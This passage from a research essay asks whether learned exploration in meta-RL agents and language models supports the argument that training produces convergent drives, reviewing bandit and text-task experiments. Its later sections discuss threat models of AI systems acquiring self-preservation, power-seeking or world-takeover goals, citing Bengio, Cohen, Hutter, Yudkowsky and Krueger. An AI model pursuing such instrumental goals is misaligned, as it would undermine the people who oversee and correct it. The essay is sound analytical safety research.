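Nie and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on UCB's histories, using the same loss as AD. Across 16 kinds of bandit, they measured each model's win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned significantly more reward. Fine-tuning raised Flash's win rate from 28% to 66%. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 60% without fine-tuning, and UCB reached 91%.

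Some of the improvement carried over to harder tasks. After training only on easy bandits with five arms, Flash had a win rate of 48% on hard ones with 20 arms, compared with 34% for the untuned model. The training and test tasks differed more than in most tests of AD, although both were bandits.

Imitation alone was not enough in a movie recommendation task, where the reward depends on both the user and the film, so the algorithm has to estimate a separate value for every pairing. Fine-tuning on raw histories gave a win rate of 29%. The win rate rose to 89% when the researchers also included UCB's reward estimates and bonuses in the text during both training and testing. In that version, ordinary code calculates the statistics, and the model does little more than add two numbers for each film and pick the one with the largest total.

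### Learning from successful attempts

Many tasks have no algorithm like UCB for a model to copy. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead let a model learn from its own best attempts. Their method, Paprika, uses ten groups of text tasks in which the model has to find something out, such as Twenty Questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery.

1. Llama 3.1 8B makes 20 or more attempts at each task, with settings that make its answers unusually varied.
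2. The researchers pair the most successful attempt, which is the one that solved the task in the fewest turns, with a worse one.
3. The model first trains to imitate the good attempts. Further training then makes the actions in the good attempt more likely relative to those in the worse one.

The losses resemble imitation, but success determines which attempts the model copies, so its exploration is return-trained in the same sense as in AMAGO-2 and First-Explore. About 22,500 attempts were enough to raise the average success rate across the ten groups by 47% of its original value.

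Tajwar and colleagues also left one group of tasks out of training at a time and tested the model on it. A model with no training on bandits still improved from 42% to 62% at identifying the best arm after 20 pulls. Most other groups improved too, though Mastermind hardly did. These tasks differ far more than two layouts of a maze do, so this is some of the better evidence that a way of exploring can carry over to other kinds of task.

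The bandit test provides limited evidence. It used only one test task and counted answers in the wrong format as failures, so some of the gain may come from following instructions more reliably. It also scored only the final answer, with no penalty for pulling a bad arm. A model trained on such tasks does not have to learn when exploring is worth a loss of reward, the problem on which RL² failed in Norman and Clune's experiments.

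### One attempt or several

Jiang and colleagues tested whether it matters that later attempts count. They trained Qwen3-4B in two ways with the same number of attempts per update. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each attempt is independent. In LaMer, their name for the three-attempt training described earlier, the model also writes a short reflection after each attempt, and it earns credit for an action according to

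$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward still to come in attempt $n$, and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole reward of a later attempt $m$. An action that fails now can still earn credit if it helps the next attempt. The table compares LaMer with the best of the ordinary methods.

| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, within three |
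|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and the online shop, LaMer does worse at first and much better by the third attempt, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some early success to gain information. Its attempts also vary more than those of the model with ordinary training, but less than those of the untrained model.

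But exploration cannot explain the whole difference. In Sokoban, the model can see the entire puzzle, so it has nothing hidden to discover, yet LaMer gained 13.5 percentage points between the first and third attempts. It must have become better at learning from a failed plan. The ordinary model never practised this, because its training attempts were independent of each other.

LaMer also did better on types of task it had not trained on. In a text-based household game, both models trained on four types of chore and were then tested on two new ones. When the chore was to cool an object and put it away, LaMer succeeded in 81% of cases and the model with ordinary training in 58%. When it was to find and place two objects, the success rates were 50% and 36%. Training LaMer took about twice as long because the attempts in a series must run one after another.

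### Whether models use the rewards in their context

Developers also give language models a record of past attempts and rewards without training them to learn from it. Performance often improves, but the rewards may not be the reason. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the attempts and either flipping the rewards so that the worst attempt appeared best, replacing them with random numbers, or removing them.

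In one experiment, Qwen 3.5 9B built up a record over 50 attempts at programming problems, or ten attempts at ScienceWorld, a text game based on school science. It did better with the record than without it, but its performance curves were almost the same whether the rewards were true, random or missing. With flipped rewards, it did slightly worse on programming, but still clearly better than with no record.

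A second experiment showed six models five fixed attempts at each of 60 programming problems from two benchmarks, for a total of 360 cases. The models were Qwen 3 4B, Qwen 3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 213 cases the attempts did not help. In 133 they helped, but true rewards did not beat both random and flipped rewards. Only 14 cases were sensitive to reward, meaning the attempts helped and true rewards did best.

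This count is hard to interpret as a measure of how much rewards matter. If rewards had no effect and no scores were tied, the true rewards would still score best in at least a third of the 147 cases that improved. The actual share was about a tenth, presumably because ties were common and tied cases counted as insensitive to rewards.

Kwon and colleagues' more informative results concern how much Qwen 3.5 9B copies earlier attempts. Seeing the worst attempt raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 0.416. Changing the rewards shifted this by at most 0.058, or 14% as much, though in the right direction. The model wrote a program identical to an earlier attempt 16% of the time without seeing those attempts, and 31% of the time when it saw them with their true rewards. Marking every attempt as a failure lowered the second rate only to about 27%, and telling the model to try something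 different had almost no effect. This resembles the copying that Schmied and colleagues found in the smallest Gemma model.

Despite these results, language models may still be able to learn from rewards in context. In a bandit, the reward is the only clue to which arm is best, and the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the best of five arms 63% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A programming problem already states what the program should do, so the reward adds much less information. The bandit prompt also gave the average reward of each arm, whereas Kwon and colleagues placed single numbers beside long programs. None of their models had been trained specifically to use such records, and they tested none with more than 100 billion parameters.

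The form of the record also matters. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong, copying fell to about 12%. LaMer likewise did better in Minesweeper with only its reflections in memory (80.5%) than with only the raw attempts (69.5%).

### Newer models and noisy measurements

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested five models on a simulated search for a good protein. Each of the 160,000 candidates is a string of four letters. The model can make 60 measurements, four per round, and must then name the best candidate. It can use each measurement to try a new candidate or, because measurements are slightly noisy, to test a promising one again. Both uses count as exploration in the broad sense. The models had no tools and no memory beyond the record of past measurements in each prompt.

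The table shows two of the three landscapes, one artificial and one that uses scrambled data from a real protein, GB1. The best possible candidate scores 8.76 in both. The simple rule mostly tries small changes to its best candidate so far, and Karim and Keon chose the number of repeats that worked best on each landscape.

| Searcher | Repeats, artificial | Final score, artificial | Repeats, GB1 | Final score, GB1 |
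|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the artificial landscape, every model did worse than the simple rule. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used most of their measurements on candidates they had already tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro retested too little and often chose its winner based on one lucky reading. On GB1, GPT-6.1 Sol did best of the models, though its lead over the simple rule is uncertain.

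The experiment did not vary how the models had been trained, so it cannot show whether imitation or reward led to these habits. The results do suggest that the models repeated candidates because they had trouble thinking of new ones likely to work, since most strings in this task are unworkable and the simulator rejects them. When Karim and Keon supplied a list of untried candidates, all three models that had repeated too much did so less often, and two of them found much better candidates on real protein data. Giving the models a tidy summary of their own measurements changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. In a bandit, by contrast, the prompt names every arm, so a shortage of ideas cannot explain why the Gemma models left so many arms untried.

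## Which kind of exploration is evidence for convergent drives

If training tends to produce convergent drives, networks trained on many tasks should come to seek information whatever their goal. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Information helps an agent to achieve most goals.
2. Training on reward strengthens behaviour that helps.
3. An agent trained on many tasks therefore acquires a general tendency to seek information, and not just a habit that suits one kind of task.
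4. The tendency persists when the agent gets a new goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the general form of this argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites both for the view that certain instrumental goals are likely to emerge whatever goal an AI starts with. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues only as a means to something else. The paper's examples are self-preservation, power-seeking and self-improvement. Information-seeking is not among them, but the same reasoning applies to it.

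Bengio and colleagues write mostly about agents that plan. A good planner could work out for each new goal that it needs information, without having any lasting tendency to look for it. In steps 2 and 3, training builds that tendency directly. An agent trained this way might keep looking for information after it stopped being useful, whereas a good planner would stop.

Step 1 has some mathematical support. If $o$ is something the agent could find out before it chooses an action $a$ with reward $r$, then

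$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(r \mid a, o)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}(r \mid a)$$

The left side is the reward an agent can expect if it learns $o$ first, and the right side is what it can expect otherwise. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent can ignore $o$. But this assumes that obtaining $o$ doesn't itself reduce the reward, and the two sides are equal if $o$ would never change the agent's choice. AD, DPT and RL² can all earn more once their contexts contain useful evidence, which fits step 1. This is weak support, though, because the researchers chose tasks with something hidden to learn.

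### AD copies a search that people designed

People had built exploration into every source algorithm that Laskin and colleagues used for AD. A3C had only a small incentive to explore, an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01. With five actions, that bonus adds at most $0.01 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.016$ per step, compared with a reward of 1 for each step on the goal. But an agent that has not yet found the goal earns no reward, so until then the bonus is the only part of the objective that favours one behaviour over another. In Watermaze the source was DQN with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, which normally means the agent acts at random 1% of the time.

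A3C learned from reward how to reach one particular goal. Every run started from scratch, so A3C never learned from reward how to explore a new task. The people who developed these algorithms chose rules that worked well, which is a kind of selection, but they did so before the transformer's training began.

This makes AD's exploration poor evidence for step 2. Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

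$$\frac{P(\text{drives} \mid E)}{P(\text{no drives} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{drives})}{P(E \mid \text{no drives})} \times \frac{P(\text{drives})}{P(\text{no drives})}$$

Here $E$ is the observation that an AD transformer explores, and "drives" is the hypothesis that training on reward produces a general tendency to seek information. A transformer that imitates an exploring source well will explore whether or not this hypothesis is true, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds barely change. If the source were a finished RL² agent, the transformer's exploration would originally come from selection by reward, but the evidence would still be in the source's training.

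We can learn more from copying about whether a tendency to explore carries over to new situations. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to imitate an expert that ran experiments. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. The expert first changed each variable in turn and observed the effects. It received its goal, to make one of the variables as large as possible, only after these experiments, and then used what it had found to choose the best action.

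In the training data, D never affected E. In the test episodes, D was part of the main influence on E, and the agent had to make E large. The agent still earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far. It had learned to experiment and to use results unlike any in its training.

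A second version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The expert experimented only on those five. The agent did the same with sets of variables that it had never seen experiments on. So an imitator can learn, without reward, to seek information before it knows its goal, use that information for several goals, and ignore useless information.

The new situations were close to the old ones. Every goal was to make some variable large, and the agent gave up no reward by experimenting, since it could earn reward only in the second phase. These results therefore give only limited support to the idea that a tendency persists under new goals (step 4). They also show that an agent can behave as if it values information when it has only copied an expert that uses information well.

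### DPT explores without any benefit from information

Lee and colleagues describe DPT as "not explicitly trained to explore". Whether it explores depends partly on how the researchers use its output, even though the weights stay the same. They took its most probable action when they gave it a fixed set of recordings, and sampled from its probabilities when it had to gather its own data. Suppose that DPT gives arm A a 60% chance of being the best. If the researchers take the most probable action, it chooses A every time until the evidence changes, but if they sample, it tries other arms 40% of the time.

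Its training also cannot strengthen an action for what it reveals. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, make a related point about systems that only predict. They assume that such a system chooses each output to be the best prediction at that moment, and does not use early outputs to make later predictions easier. On this assumption, it takes an action for some further end only when it is predicting an agent that would.

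DPT and AD fit this description during training, because their contexts come from recordings that the network's outputs cannot alter. Methods like ASTEROID partly change this, since the learner's own actions fill the context. But each update only improves the predictions for a given context, and gives no credit to the actions that produced a helpful context.

Varying how much reward exploration can lose would show the difference between imitated and return-trained exploration. Suppose a safe arm always gives 0.5, while a second arm always gives 1 in 20% of tasks and always gives some lower amount $x$ in the others. Someone who knows the task would pull the second arm in 20% of cases, so an ideal DPT starts with it 20% of the time, whether $x$ is 0 or −10. With ten pulls, an ideal return-maximiser tries the second arm when $x$ is 0, because trying it once and then keeping the better arm earns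 5.6 on average, while the safe arm earns 5. When $x$ is −10, the same strategy averages −2.4, so the return-maximiser stays with the safe arm.

DPT shows that a network can explore well without any reward for information, so good exploration in other networks is weaker evidence that they value information. Rentschler and Roberts similarly found that a network trained on reward kept exploring a bandit even when rewards in later episodes did not count.

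### An arm that is never worth pulling for its own reward

A better test of step 2 is an action that only makes sense because of what it reveals, like reading the sign in the example of ten doors. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports such an experiment on a recurrent network trained on return, much like RL². The bandit had eleven arms, and each episode lasted five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, always gave 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh arm gave a reward between 0.1 and 1 that indicated which arm was the target. For example, 0.2 meant arm 2.

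At the start of an episode, the eleventh arm has an expected reward of 0.55 and each of the others has 1.4, so pulling the eleventh arm first lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.85. The agent can then pull the target arm four times for a reward of 5 each time, which brings the average total to 20.55. Trying the ordinary arms one by one and staying with the target once it is found averages only 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then pulled the target. Thompson sampling searched the ordinary arms instead, even when it had the correct prior.

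This is the most direct support for step 2 among these experiments. Neither sampling from uncertain guesses nor always choosing the highest expected reward would lead the model to choose the eleventh arm. Training included an entropy bonus, but its weight fell from 1 to 0, so by the end only reward favoured that choice.

Norman and Clune got the opposite result with their safe arm, where RL² learned not to explore. VariBAD, a related method that explicitly estimates what is still unknown about the task, also did poorly in their tests. A likely reason is how soon exploring starts to pay in each task. Suppose the agent pulls the eleventh arm and then picks the target with probability $q$ on each of the four pulls that follow. Its average total is

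$$0.55 + 4\,(1 + 4q) = 4.55 + 16q$$

An agent that picks ordinary arms at random earns 7, so getting information raises its return once $q$ exceeds about 15%. Random choice gives a $q$ of 10%. If the agent has learned to search the ordinary arms well, the threshold rises to about 40%. In the simplified version of Norman and Clune's bandit, the threshold was picking the better of two arms about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An untrained network is therefore much closer to the threshold in the eleven-armed bandit.

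Training on reward therefore strengthens information-seeking under some conditions and weakens it under others, even when information-seeking would increase reward in the long run. Step 2 holds for behaviour that helps the agent at its current skill level, but it can fail for behaviour that would help only a more skilled agent.

### Why only return-trained exploration might count

The best case for counting only return-trained exploration is that imitated exploration would stay the same if the rewards were reversed. If someone multiplied every reward in AD's Dark Room recordings by −1 but left the actions unchanged, the transformer would still learn to search the room, find the square that now gives −1, and return to it in every later episode. DPT would do the same, because its labels would not change. An RL² agent trained with the reversed rewards would learn to avoid the square.

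An imitator's exploration therefore doesn't depend on whether exploring helps it. The argument for drives is about behaviour that becomes stronger because it helps, so this is a good reason not to count AD and DPT as evidence for step 2.

Exploration learned by imitation could still be harmful, and it is still relevant to whether a tendency can be general, because how a network acquired a tendency is separate from how widely the tendency applies. The imitator trained by Lampinen and colleagues transferred its experiments to new sets of variables more clearly than many return-trained agents have transferred theirs.

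### Whether copied tendencies matter as much

Bengio and colleagues are concerned with what systems do after training, and on that view a copied drive may be as important as one produced by reward. They expect a language model, which learns to continue text written by people, to pick up the full range of human goals, especially convergent ones such as self-preservation and power-seeking. A prompt can lead the model to write as a particular kind of person, with goals that aren't in the prompt. Many people are also curious, so a model could acquire a broad tendency to seek information by imitating them.

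There is some evidence that language models can use strategies they have only read about. Lampinen and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model, trained only to predict text, a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning. The model could then apply the same experimental strategy to new causal structures. However, the examples showed it what to do, so the result doesn't show that it tends to experiment unprompted.

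Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that imitation limits how dangerous copied goals can be. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had, so an AI that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a person. Since training pushes an advanced imitator to be hard to tell apart from a human, they think this outcome is very unlikely.

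The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and Michael Cohen is an author of both. The safety argument is about total control and extinction. Ordinary human curiosity or a wish to stay alive would make an imitation more accurate, so the argument gives no reason to expect an imitator to lack them. Bengio and colleagues add that AI systems could work faster than people, draw on more knowledge than any one person has, and run as many copies that communicate quickly. A group of copies might do things that no person could, even if each copy acted much as a person would.

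A theorem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) has the same limitation. It applies to an imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help, and needs to do so less and less often. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator. This helps if the demonstrator would hardly ever do something dangerous to get information, but it doesn't protect against tendencies that the demonstrator often shows.

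An imitator might also develop drives that it did not copy. Cohen and Hutter answer several arguments for this, three of which bear on information-seeking:

- **Choosing what to think about.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention. The part of the network that makes these decisions would have accurate prediction as its goal, and might seek control over the world to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever had visible effects inside the computation. The simplest model of its situation ends there, so it would have no reason to think that it could affect anything outside.
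- **Reasoning about means and ends.** Yudkowsky also pointed out that a system that can simulate human planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but say that working out a plan does not carry it out. A routine that plans someone's emails has not sent any.
- **A simpler goal than the human one.** The AI researcher David Krueger suggested that "achieve X as well as possible" is often simpler than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler version. Cohen and Hutter reply that an AI clever enough to take over the world could tell the difference between human plans and optimal ones.

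The last reply assumes that the imitator is very accurate. In the language-model experiments described earlier, the model rewarded for matching UCB's choices instead learned a greedier formula and explored less than its teacher. This shows that a limited imitator can settle on a rule that agrees with its teacher most of the time but differs in cases that matter, though exploring less is not the power-seeking that Krueger had in mind.

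For current language models, it is hard to separate the effects of copying and reward. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that training keeps close to a purely predictive model. A common way to write this objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}), \qquad \text{with the solution} \quad \pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

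where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the predictive model and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the agent to it. Suppose an action that reveals something useful leads to a return 1 higher than any alternative, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of that action by about 7.4. If the predictive model takes it 10% of the time, the trained agent takes it 45% of the time. If the predictive model takes it 1% of the time, the trained agent does so only 7% of the time. Someone who sees only the finished agent cannot tell how much of its curiosity came from people's writing and how much from reward. The same problem affects the tests that Bengio and colleagues cite as early evidence of instrumental goals in advanced models.

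Curiosity that a model copied from humans could still be indirect evidence for the argument. Rentschler and Roberts note that humans and animals explore all the time, although they have no clear biological mechanism that rewards exploration directly, as they do for eating. If people are curious because curiosity helped them with many different goals, that supports steps 1 to 3 for people, but a model that learned curiosity from their writing is not a second, independent case.

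### Why neither kind may count yet

A sceptic can doubt that the return-trained network's use of the eleventh arm shows a drive. This revealing arm was in the same position in every episode, so the network could solve the task by always pulling arm 11 first and then choosing the arm its reward indicated. It did not need to recognise that an action was informative, or to look for informative actions anywhere else. Any good strategy for a task with a hidden fact has to find out that fact before using it, so success shows that training worked but not that the network values information in general.

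The same study gives evidence of how specialised such strategies can be. Some networks trained on two-armed bandits where the arms' chances of paying out added up to 1, so a pull of either arm gave information about both. These networks did very well on such bandits, including ones with easier or harder odds than in training. But they did worse on bandits with unrelated arms than a network trained on those, because each network had learned which information was useful in its own kind of task.

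When the reward changes, return-trained agents can fail to look for the new one. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues' standard agent had always earned reward for walking forwards, and it did not adjust when the reward was for walking backwards or crouching instead. An agent with a persistent tendency to seek information should have tried other movements to find out what reward they earned.

Two results are good replies to the sceptic. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent trained on billions of tasks with different goals and hidden rules, a much broader range than a family of bandits, and experimented successfully in new tasks, including some designed by hand. Tajwar and colleagues' Paprika improved on whole groups of text tasks that it had not trained on, as we would expect if step 3 is right.

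Both replies have a weak point. The Adaptive Agent's tasks all came from one simulated world, and its failed experiments used up time but didn't make it give up any reward it could otherwise count on. Paprika started from a language model that had already been trained on text about how people solve puzzles and test guesses, so training on success may have brought out a copied strategy instead of creating a new one. The broadest transfer comes from a model in which copying plays a large part, and the clearest evidence of selection by reward comes from very narrow tasks. So the sceptic is largely right about steps 3 and 4, but the eleventh arm is still evidence for step 2.

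### Tests that could tell the cases apart

Four changes to a task would help show why an agent explores. The table gives the behaviour to expect from each kind of agent.

| Change | Copies a source | Samples uncertain guesses | Values information as a means | Seeks information for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price of information | Explores as its source would | Ignores the size of the price | Stops when the price exceeds the benefit | Continues beyond that point |
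| Add a revealing action that is never best in itself | Takes it if its source would | Never takes it | Takes it when it pays | Takes it even when it doesn't pay |
| Make information useless | Explores as its source would | Still tries uncertain options | Stops | Continues |
| Change what earns reward | Repeats its source's kind of search | Considers only possibilities from its training | Looks for what earns reward now | Looks around whatever the reward |

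An imitator of a good enough source would behave just like an agent that values information as a means. The tests can therefore identify an imitator only if its source would behave differently from such an agent, as UCB and Thompson sampling would when a revealing action is available.

**Reward given up to explore.** Norman and Clune varied how much reward RL² and HyperX had to give up to explore. They also found that VariBAD did poorly when exploring meant giving up reward. These failures came from the difficulty of learning to explore, so they do not show how an agent that has already learned to explore would respond if it had to give up a different amount of reward.

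**A revealing action.** The recurrent network in *Learning to reinforcement learn* passed this test, where it was compared with UCB and Thompson sampling. The ideal solutions for AD and DPT give clear predictions of how those methods would behave, but these predictions are not measurements of a trained transformer.

Rentschler and Roberts made information useless by replacing the bandit after every pull, but they measured reward, not whether the agent kept trying different arms. Lampinen and colleagues recorded the agent's choices, but their imitator skipped irrelevant variables because its expert had skipped them. The recurrent network stopped pulling the eleventh arm once it had identified the target, but it had learned to do so from reward in training.

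Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues tested a new reward rule on return-trained agents that control a walking body. Lampinen and colleagues' imitator had to pursue different goals, but a cue always indicated which variable to increase, so the imitator never had to discover what earned reward.

None of these studies ran any of the four tests on AD, DPT and RL² together. The eleven-armed bandit would be a good place to start, with two changes. Researchers would label the revealing arm and move it to a new position in each episode, so that the agent could not memorise where it was. The arm would also reveal the target through a signal separate from its reward, so that researchers could set the reward freely.

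The researchers could then compare each agent with the best possible strategy. With five pulls left, the revealing arm is worth pulling if its reward is above −9, because the agent can then earn 20 from the remaining four pulls, while an ordinary search would earn 11 from all five. With two pulls left, the limit is −1.8. With one pull left, the information is useless, so the revealing arm is worth pulling only if its reward is above 1.4. If a network trained only on five-pull episodes with rewards near 0.5 still stopped at about the right limits, that would be good evidence that it weighs what information is worth. If it still chose the revealing arm on the last pull when the reward was below 1.4, it would be giving up reward for information it could no longer use.
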